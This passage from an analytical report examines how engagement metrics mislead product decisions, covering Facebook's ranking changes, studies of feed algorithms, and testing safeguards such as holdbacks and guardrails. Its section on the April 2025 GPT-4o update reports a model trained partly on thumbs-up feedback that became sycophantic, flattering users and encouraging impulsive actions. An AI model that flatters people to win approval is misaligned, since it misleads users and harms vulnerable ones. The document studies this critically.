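MSI helped Facebook's business at first. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. According to Metz, a research note from November 2019 also found gains in revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. Hagey and Horwitz write that total time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, so people may have spent less time on Facebook's other features.

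The gains varied by country. In April 2018, Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September, the company had chosen 11 countries where it gave video more weight. In early 2019, about a year after Facebook launched MSI to reverse the fall in engagement, the ranking team concluded that it was no longer an effective way to increase sessions.

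In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had declined. The one clear benefit was that people found posts from close friends more meaningful and these posts were more trustworthy, but the memos concluded that the extra weight on comments and reshares did more harm than good. Researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

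Publishers also changed what they made, which is an example of the adversarial failure described earlier. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had attracted 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Facebook researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative.

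Political parties made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its output because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These complaints are useful because publishers and parties could see how their own posts performed. But they also had an interest in blaming Facebook, since the change reduced readership for many of them. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. Traffic to Breitbart, a combative right-wing news site, fell by 46%, so not all divisive publishers benefited.

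Facebook staff proposed several remedies. One was to reduce "downstream MSI", a term that raised a post's ranking if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests on political and health posts, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but she reported his condition in a memo: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

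Under that condition MSI became a guardrail as well as a target. If a boost spreads a comment thread containing a false rumour, removing the boost will usually reduce comments, so the fix counts as a loss on MSI, the metric that caused the problem.

### The angry reaction

Facebook's handling of emoji reactions is the best evidence that it could have acted earlier with little downside. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reports that Facebook began counting each reaction as five likes in 2017. Employees warned then that this could favour controversial posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

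Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four times that of a like in 2018, and to 1.5 times in 2020. That September, it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and set "love" and "sad" at twice the weight of a like. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users were as active as before.

The article's headline makes anger seem more central than it was. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Facebook had given all five new reactions the same weight. A 2020 document counted 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry reactions would be worth about 2.1 billion likes and the "love" reactions 55 billion. Angry reactions therefore made up a small part of the total points, but they mattered a lot for the posts where they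 were concentrated.

Staff also found that some of the usual remedies barely worked. Facebook often demoted a suspicious post by halving its score. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and half a billion would still put a post at the top of the feed.

Even the choice of zero had little to do with measurement. According to Metz, the July 2020 proposal says the team discussed weights of 0 and 0.5 with the communications department to see which was "more externally defendable".

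### Outside evidence on the 2018 change

Most of this account comes from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from Facebook. Independent researchers can't see what the News Feed showed people in 2018, so they have to use indirect evidence.

In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. They sampled a tenth of these and used language models to classify 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023. They used the trend before each major change to predict what would have happened without it.

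The 2018 update raised the political share of posts by an estimated 15.5% in the first year and 22.1% by the fourth. A share of 18%, the average in the data, would rise to just under 21% in the first year. The number of political posts hardly changed, which implies that non-political posts fell by about 16% relative to the forecast.

Zaman and colleagues think the update filtered out non-political posts that attracted little engagement. But their data cover what pages published, not what Facebook showed to users, so a post that Facebook ranked lower would still appear in them. Pages may have published fewer of these posts once the posts stopped reaching people. That would fit Peretti's complaint that videos and articles about animals and self-care had trouble getting attention. The researchers call their results directional because other changes and events, including elections and the pandemic,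 overlapped with the period.

However, *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative news posts on Facebook in six countries got fewer reactions and comments than other news posts and no more shares, though the pattern varied greatly between news outlets. This suggests that a general preference for bad news isn't enough to explain what Facebook's staff saw. It doesn't refute what the Polish and Spanish parties said, because their posts were attacks on opponents rather than news.

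*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) suggests that the update may have increased both engagement and ideological segregation, as people on each side engaged with more extreme material. The paper offers this as an interpretation of trends in the data and has no control group to test it.

### How Facebook responded

Facebook denied the broader accusation that it had ignored its own research. Nick Clegg, its vice president of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that the newspaper had selected quotations to make complex questions look simple. He argued that some ideas from researchers have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so rejecting one doesn't mean the company ignored the problem. He didn't dispute the point values. A spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that political divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before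 Facebook existed.

Both points are fair, but neither rebuts the narrower criticism that the formula rewarded posts Facebook's own researchers considered harmful. The company gradually moved towards its critics on this. In August 2021, it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues quote a later internal description of Facebook removing "all weight" from predicted comments and shares on such posts.

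The effects of the later changes are uncertain too. Zaman and colleagues estimate that an earlier change in February 2021 meant to reduce political content lowered the number of political posts by only about half a percent and left their share unchanged. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that people saw less news over the following years. Reducing all news also hides accurate reporting, so it isn't the same as correcting the reward for divisive posts.

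### ChatGPT: an update that users preferred

OpenAI trains its chatbot, ChatGPT, partly on people's reactions to its answers. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used by default. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

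In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and made other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

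Changes that are harmless on their own can cause a problem when combined. Suppose the total reward is the main score plus w times a user feedback score. An honest answer gets 1.0 on the main score and 0.6 on feedback, while a flattering one gets 0.8 and 0.9. The flattering answer scores higher overall when 0.3w is greater than 0.2, or when w is above about 0.67. If w starts at 0 and two changes each add 0.4, either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer first.

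OpenAI then tested candidate versions on a small number of users. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

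The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. OpenAI's written guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not specifically test for it before launches. So OpenAI had to weigh its testers' impressions against good scores on its standard evaluations and favourable A/B tests, and it chose to launch.

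The A/B tests were weak evidence on this point because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training reward. The ranking formulas described earlier had the same problem. Daily returns were a separate measure, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

Many users complained as soon as the update was public. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its longer post, the company added that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and would test for sycophancy in its reviews.

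Restoring the earlier version didn't solve the problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, including the March version OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases can't show how much of the harm came from any one update, particularly one that was available for only a few days.

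In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and better at recognising signs of mental illness. Some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the attention to return visits, saying they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits often do show this, but the April update had also done well on them.

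In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, a report on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, described OpenAI as increasingly emphasising that ChatGPT should contradict users when they are wrong. OpenAI's stated aim now clearly differs from what the thumbs-up button rewarded in 2025. It's harder to tell how much weight the company still gives to users returning daily when it chooses between versions.

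### Which reversals were measured

To show a controlled reversal, a company must follow randomly assigned groups long enough to see an effect change direction. Only YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos and Facebook's removal of its quality terms clearly meet that standard.

| Case | Result of a controlled comparison | What rests on documents, company statements or inference |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, "trashy" videos | Demoting them lowered watch time at three weeks and raised it by three months | No independent researcher has confirmed the company's figures |
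| Facebook, quality terms removed | Activity was higher after one month and lower after two years | The results come from leaked documents and a journalist's book |
| Bing, bug | Queries and revenue rose while results got worse | The later loss of users is an inference |
| Google, ads | People's willingness to click depended on the quality of earlier ads | The neutral or positive effect on business is Google's own conclusion |
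| Instagram, notifications | No published reversal | Meta reports fewer notifications and a higher click-through rate |
| YouTube, watch time | Less clicking and more watching | The long-term gain in retention comes from a company engineer |
| Facebook, MSI | Daily use mostly rose in the tests of August 2018 | Evidence of divisive effects comes from internal research, complaints and indirect data |
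| ChatGPT, April update | Users preferred the new version and returned more often | The harm rests on testers' judgement, public complaints and OpenAI's admission |

The Bing, MSI and ChatGPT cases lack a measured reversal, but in all three, the metrics that decision-makers watched could stay high while the product got worse for users.

These cases also don't show how often engagement metrics fail, because the news rarely covers a proxy that works. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement usually keeps people on a platform. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds in roughly chronological order, and over the next three months their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The feeds used for comparison were also ranked partly on quality, so the difference can't be attributed to engagement alone.

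## Whether engagement measures what users value

Users spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds were chronological, but this doesn't show whether they missed anything they valued. Even a proxy metric that predicted retention perfectly wouldn't show that either.

### The case for trusting what people choose

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Nobody has to open YouTube or keep paying for Netflix, so people who come back every week presumably get something out of it. Using a service also takes up their time, whereas they can tell a researcher that they would like to watch more documentaries without giving anything up.

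People seem to use a service more when its recommendations suit them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much less people would watch if Netflix chose its recommendations in simpler ways. The researchers built a statistical model of how two million users chose among about 7,000 titles. Each day in the model, a user watches one title or nothing, depending on their viewing history and on what Netflix recommends. The researchers then replaced these recommendations with ones chosen in the simpler ways.

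| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, the personalised method Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The current system's advantage comes mostly from matching titles to people. The researchers compared how likely someone is to watch a title Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference came from recommending titles to people who were already likely to watch them. Another 42% came from the recommendation influencing those people more than it would have influenced others. Only 7% was the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

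These figures come from a model, not from a test in which Netflix switched off its recommender. The researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly made some categories of titles more or less prominent. The model's predicted shifts in viewing between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the shifts in the experiment.

The researchers, most of whom worked at Netflix, wanted to measure the value of recommendations to the company. They expect higher retention to also reflect a greater benefit to users, but they decline to make precise claims about that benefit because it depends on why recommendations increase viewing. Someone might watch more because the films are better or because the next one is hard to resist.

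A choice also shows only what someone expected to like. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulates users who choose films before they know how much they will like them. Simulated users who watched a more diverse mix weren't always better off, although Zielnicki and colleagues treat diverse viewing as a sign of long-term satisfaction.

### Posts that people can't resist

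Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a platform can misread people's choices even if it only wants to make them happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest hoped the host would take it away.

In one model of user behaviour, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's preferences count as what the user values. If a post appeals to the impulsive side, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, considering how the impulsive side will behave.

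The result depends on four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective side.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective side is still interested.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness.

The reflective side stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. After that the posts are worth nothing to the user, who nevertheless reads one more with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on. These extra posts add up to p/(1 − p) on average, and each wastes time worth W. Therefore

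session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. Here is an example with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Posts per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

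The second and third versions both raise the average session from 10 posts to 14, so an A/B test on session length would show no difference between them, although one makes the user better off and the other much worse off. Retention doesn't help either, because the user in this example keeps coming back until p passes 0.83 and then abruptly quits. Real users differ, so some would leave earlier and retention would fall gradually. But the company would still notice only the people for whom the app had become worse than not using it, and not those who stayed and got less out of it.

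Appealing to impulse isn't always bad, because a gripping post may also be a good one. Suppose the value of a post rises with its moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The net benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when p is about 0.90. Sessions are longest at that point, at nearly 19 posts, so a platform that maximised session length would leave the user with no net benefit. The freedom to leave protects people from a service that makes them worse off overall, but it doesn't guarantee them any of the benefit the service could provide. The viewers in Immorlica and colleagues' model of clickbait are in the same position.

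The model doesn't show how often this happens. It also assumes, as critics of engagement tend to, that the reflective side is right. Someone who plans to watch a documentary and puts on a comedy instead may have made the better choice.

### Choices don't show how much people gain

Engagement can be a poor measure of what users value even if they always choose what is best for them, because a click on something a person loves counts the same as a click on something they find barely acceptable. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) study what happens when a platform optimises such a count.

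On each visit in the model, the platform shows the user two items, and the user picks the better one or does something else. Popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone, and doing something else has a base value of 0. Niche items have a base value of (1 − p)/p for fans, who make up a share p of users, and −1 for everyone else. This p is unrelated to moreishness. The model adds random variation to every value, so people don't always choose the same type.

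If 10% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 9 to them. The model's formulas give these results for a single visit:

| Items shown | User | Chance of choosing an item | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | Anyone | 84% | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | Fan | Almost 100% | 9.00 |
| One popular, one niche | Not a fan | 76% | 1.41 |

Showing everyone one item of each type raises the average value of a visit by 16% but lowers the chance of engagement from 84% to 78%. The fans gain a lot, but their engagement was already high, so it can't rise much. Besbes and colleagues prove that if the share of fans is small enough, a platform that maximises engagement will never show niche items, so it will never find out who the fans are.

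One proposed policy starts with one item of each type and goes back to two popular items if a user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan. The platform only has to observe what people choose, without asking how much they liked it. Engagement falls only temporarily, while fans benefit on every later visit. If the platform gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, this policy lowers total engagement by 0.12% and raises total user value by 53.4%, compared with showing only popular items. If the platform counts only the current visit, engagement falls by 10.6%. A short A/B test could therefore lead a company to reject a policy that barely reduces engagement in the long run.

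The size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumption that niche items are worth more the fewer fans they have. If 1% of users were fans, a niche item would be worth 99 to each of them, compared with 1 for a popular item. In the example with 10% fans, giving every fan one niche item would raise average user value by 38% once the platform had found the fans. If niche items were worth 3 to them instead of 9, the gain would be only about 7%. But Besbes and colleagues also simulated other distributions of value, with a platform that didn't know in advance how much users liked either type of item. Avoiding niche items still gained very little engagement and lost a lot of value.

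### Asking Twitter users about their feeds

Researchers can check whether a real ranking has this problem by asking people about the posts it selects. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalised feed, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, saying whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one (their stated preference) and how it made them feel.

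The table shows how the personalised feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. All of these differences are statistically significant.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
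| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing political side | −0.17 |

Twitter's A/B tests found that people spent more time on the platform with the personalised feed. Yet people barely preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. This is some of the most direct evidence of a gap between engagement and what users value. Because both feeds reflected whom people had chosen to follow, those choices alone can't explain the difference.

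The audit doesn't support the harshest criticism of engagement ranking, though. Readers slightly preferred the personalised selection overall, and it made them happier as well as angrier.

Some kinds of engagement may also be better guides than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured the personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, of 715 American X users in autumn 2024, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their own values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's algorithm amplified correlated negatively with their own (−0.15). In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

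People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the person's party. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X's formula gives predicted replies much more weight than predicted likes. If this explanation is right, the heavy weight on replies is more of a problem than the use of engagement itself.

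The evidence for this explanation is thin. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only about 65 of the 961 (6.8%) were replies. They also say that the explanation still needs a causal test.

### Changing what people see

Researchers have used browser extensions to reorder posts in people's real feeds. These experiments test what people would do if a platform ranked their feeds differently, which audits don't show.

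Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran such an experiment on X for ten days in the summer of 2024 and reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For about half of the 727 participants, chosen at random, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added more of these posts to the treatment group's feeds. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

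People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. People who saw fewer also reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by nearly 4 points) while scrolling. These emotional effects no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment.

When Piccardi and colleagues showed people fewer hostile posts, the share of posts that people liked fell from 4.96% to 4.15%, a drop of 16%, and the share they reposted fell from 0.74% to 0.46%, a drop of 38%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. But the data don't support their suggestion that any effect on engagement would be small, because the experiment can't rule out losses that a platform would consider serious.

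A much larger experiment lasted six months. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the desktop feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned people to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

- Two moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage.
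- One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties.
- One replaced them with political posts likely to appeal to both sides.
- One added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

On average, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points out of 100. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise means X's own ranking had not maximised time spent, perhaps because it ranks posts by a weighted sum of actions such as replies rather than by time spent.

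Moving away from engagement ranking didn't always reduce the time people spent on a platform, but it didn't make them happier. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The feed that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. The news feed was also one of the two that significantly reduced hostility between the parties, so a change can be good for society without being what users want. The other was the feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage, and it didn't significantly worsen people's experiences.

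An experiment on the social network Bluesky, described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), gave a more encouraging result. William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election: one ranked by predicted engagement, one chronological, and one that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed.

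The experiment doesn't show that a company could adopt the third feed without losing users. According to the supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), participants had agreed to use Bluesky "in certain ways" for the eight weeks, so their use is weak evidence of what they would have done otherwise. The study's engagement feed also had no significant effect on how much people posted, liked or shared. It may have been a weak imitation of the rankings that large platforms have tuned for years, and people might enjoy those more.

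### The limits of asking people

If engagement is unreliable, a platform could rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if its reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and selecting the top ten of about twenty. This feed contained less anger and political hostility than Twitter's personalised feed, and readers felt happier.

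But the feed was less hostile almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. It contained about as many attacks on the other side as before, and fewer tweets from that side. People's considered preferences can therefore be as partisan as their clicks. Milli and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced the bias towards people's own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be more deliberate.

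The researchers made a small change to the simulation, giving priority to tweets without hostility when several had the same score. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The readers' answers alone didn't establish that hostility was bad, so someone still had to decide that. The simulation also couldn't show whether people would have used such a feed more or less, and about half of its tweets came from Twitter's engagement ranking.

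Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey, 5,700 to the second and 3,739 to the third. They found no sign that dropout had distorted their comparisons, but a platform that surveys its users can easily misjudge how satisfied they are. Suppose 60% of viewers are satisfied with a video, and 1% of satisfied viewers answer a survey about it, compared with 3% of dissatisfied viewers. Out of 10,000 viewers, the platform hears from 60 satisfied and 120 dissatisfied people, and concludes that only a third were satisfied. Collecting more answers in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

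The answers may be inaccurate. People may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, or stop paying attention after rating twenty tweets. They may also misjudge what a feed amplifies. Participants in Epstein and colleagues' study thought X amplified values somewhat similar to their own, when on average it amplified values that conflicted with theirs.

Choices and survey answers become harder to interpret if the feed changes what people think. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged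 more and moved towards more conservative opinions. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, which suggests that the algorithm's influence lasted after people stopped using it.

Not every change to a feed affects opinions. In a Facebook experiment described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers substantially reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources, but this didn't make them less polarised. But if a feed does have a lasting influence, asking people what they want after years of using it won't recover the preferences they had before. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's study, a simulated user's tastes drifted towards whatever the system recommended. Real users may likewise sincerely approve of a feed partly because it has shaped their tastes.

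## Safeguards and what each can detect

### Better tests before any proxy

If a team wants a proxy metric because retention barely moves, it should first check whether a better test would solve the problem. Zito and colleagues recommend trying larger tests, longer tests, or an analysis limited to the users the change affected. Each lets the team judge the change by the north star metric itself.

Limiting the analysis to users who see a change can reduce the number of users a test needs. Suppose 10% of the music service's subscribers visit its podcast page, and a redesign raises retention among them by 0.5 percentage points. Across all subscribers the gain is only 0.05 points, which takes about 2.3 million users per group to detect. If the team compares only visitors, it needs about 23,500 per group, or 235,000 subscribers per group before non-visitors are excluded. This works only if the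 redesign doesn't change who visits the page, because otherwise the visitors in the two groups are no longer comparable. The analysis also misses any effect on people who never open the page.

Microsoft also reduces noise with a method called CUPED, which uses people's behaviour before the test to remove differences between users that have nothing to do with the change. If behaviour before and during the test has a correlation of 0.7, CUPED removes about half the variance, so the test needs about half as many users. It can't help with new users, who have no earlier behaviour. Dmitriev reports in *A/B Testing at Scale* that Microsoft took about two years to implement it correctly.

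Running a test longer is a less dependable safeguard. For many metrics, the confidence interval narrows in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of users. But its width also depends on the metric's standard deviation divided by its mean, and Dmitriev notes that for Bing's sessions per user this ratio changes during the test. If the number of users doubles while the ratio rises by 41%, the interval stays as wide as before. People also delete cookies or switch devices, so the same person may see both versions. Users who remain at the end differ from the average user, and a team that compares only them will miss anyone the change drove away.

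Sigerson and colleagues report that at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months. But the experts at their workshop agreed that platforms can't run tests long enough to observe the outcomes they care about most, which they track by the quarter or year.

### Holdbacks

After an A/B test, Spotify often releases the change to 90% of users and keeps 10% on the old version for several weeks. Schultzberg writes that this lets the company measure retention at, for example, six weeks. The holdback can show that a particular launch failed, but one failure is weak evidence against the proxy that led to the launch, because even a good proxy is sometimes wrong.

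Google tests the proxy itself with a cumulative holdback, which covers all the launches that teams based on that proxy. Zito and colleagues call it the best tool they have found for this. Because teams use one proxy to choose many launches, the company needs to know the combined effect of those launches.

The combined effect of many launches is also easier to measure than the effect of one. Suppose the music service withholds the launches from 100,000 subscribers and compares them with everyone else. At 95% retention, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points, which is more than the 0.05 points the team expects from a single launch. After twenty such launches, the expected gain is a full point, more than fourteen standard errors. If the measured gain is only 0.3 points, the team knows its forecasts were far too high.

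To find out why, the team should compare likes as well. Suppose the twenty tests reported gains in likes that add up to 10%. If the other users like only 3% more songs than the holdback group, the winner's curse probably explains much of the shortfall. If they like 10% more, the gains in the proxy were real but didn't bring the expected retention.

A cumulative holdback measures the combined effect of many launches, so it can't show which ones did harm, and good launches can hide bad ones in the total. It tests a single proxy only if the team separates the launches by the metric used to decide them. Bing, for example, kept 10% of eligible users in a global holdout, which it changed once a year, and ran experiments on the other 90%. Comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of those experiments, whatever metrics the teams used.

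If the launches are good, users in the holdback miss the benefit. In the example, if the launches raised retention by one point, the service would lose about 1,000 subscribers from a holdback of 100,000, or 100,000 subscribers if it held back 10% of its 100 million. Engineers also have to keep the old version working.

On a social network, a holdback also affects people outside it. Suppose a shared-playlist feature works only if both friends have it. With 10% of users held back, everyone else can use it with only 90% of their friends on average. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) shows that this dilutes the effect even in small tests, and corrects for it by accounting for how much exposure the test created.

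Some holdbacks last for years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a group that Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016, whose members saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. That is good evidence that ranking increases use over the long term. But a holdback can't show whether using the service more makes people better off, and it misses changes in what creators make.

### Refitting the proxy

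Zito and colleagues advise companies to recalculate a proxy's weights regularly from recent experiments, then test the new version on experiments left out of the calculation. Google does this every five or six months. If likes no longer predict retention in the recent experiments, their weight falls.

Refitting detects such a change only after a delay. Suppose the music service refits its proxy in January, and in February its teams start designing features to attract likes. They can launch these features for five months before the next refit, and even that refit may include many older tests in which likes still predicted the north star metric. Using only the newest tests would detect the change sooner but make the weights noisier. The company must also keep running some tests long enough to measure the north star metric.

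Refitting the weights more often doesn't help detect harm that appears after the tests end. Google estimated the long-term effect from the last week of 30-day tests, so a change that drives people away after three months could look harmless every time Google recalculated the weights. Refitting can also move the problem to another metric, because once the weight on likes falls and the weight on saved songs rises, teams have a reason to promote the save button.

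### Guardrails in use

Bing's test of site links shows how a guardrail can improve a change instead of just blocking it. Site links are extra links in an advertisement that lead to different parts of the advertiser's website. According to *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013), the team wanted to increase revenue per user without worsening key measures of user engagement. In the test, revenue rose but the user metrics fell, probably because the larger ads took up more of the page.

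Bing then showed fewer ads per search to make room for the links. Dmitriev describes a version that fit an average of three ads with links into the space of four ordinary ads. The redesigned page raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year with a neutral effect on users. A team that looked only at revenue would have launched the first version without looking for a better one.

A "neutral" result, like a flat retention result, may hide a small loss, and small losses can add up. Suppose a change lowers sessions per user by 0.05%, and the test's standard error is 0.1%. The guardrail has only about a 7% chance of detecting the loss. After forty such launches, sessions per user would be down by about 2%, although nearly every launch had passed. A larger test would detect more of these losses, and a cumulative holdback would measure their total.

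Guardrails also miss any harm that nobody measures. Bing's guardrails measured engagement too, so they could protect users from a cluttered page but not from one that wasted their time in a way that brought them back more often. A badly chosen guardrail can even protect the wrong thing, as when Facebook's leaders wouldn't accept a material loss in MSI to reduce harmful reshares.

### Several proxies

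Schultzberg recommends several different proxies that all correlate with the long-term outcome. A pulsing like button raises likes, but probably not the number of days people listen or how often they finish an album. If only likes rise, the team has reason to doubt the result.

This works much less well if the proxies share an error. Suppose each proxy's effect equals the true effect on retention plus an unrelated error with the same variance. One proxy then has a correlation of 0.71 with retention. The average of k proxies has a correlation of

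1 / √(1 + [1 + (k − 1)r] / k)

where r is the correlation between their errors. With four proxies and independent errors, the correlation rises to 0.89. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises only to 0.74, and even a hundred such proxies wouldn't get it above 0.75.

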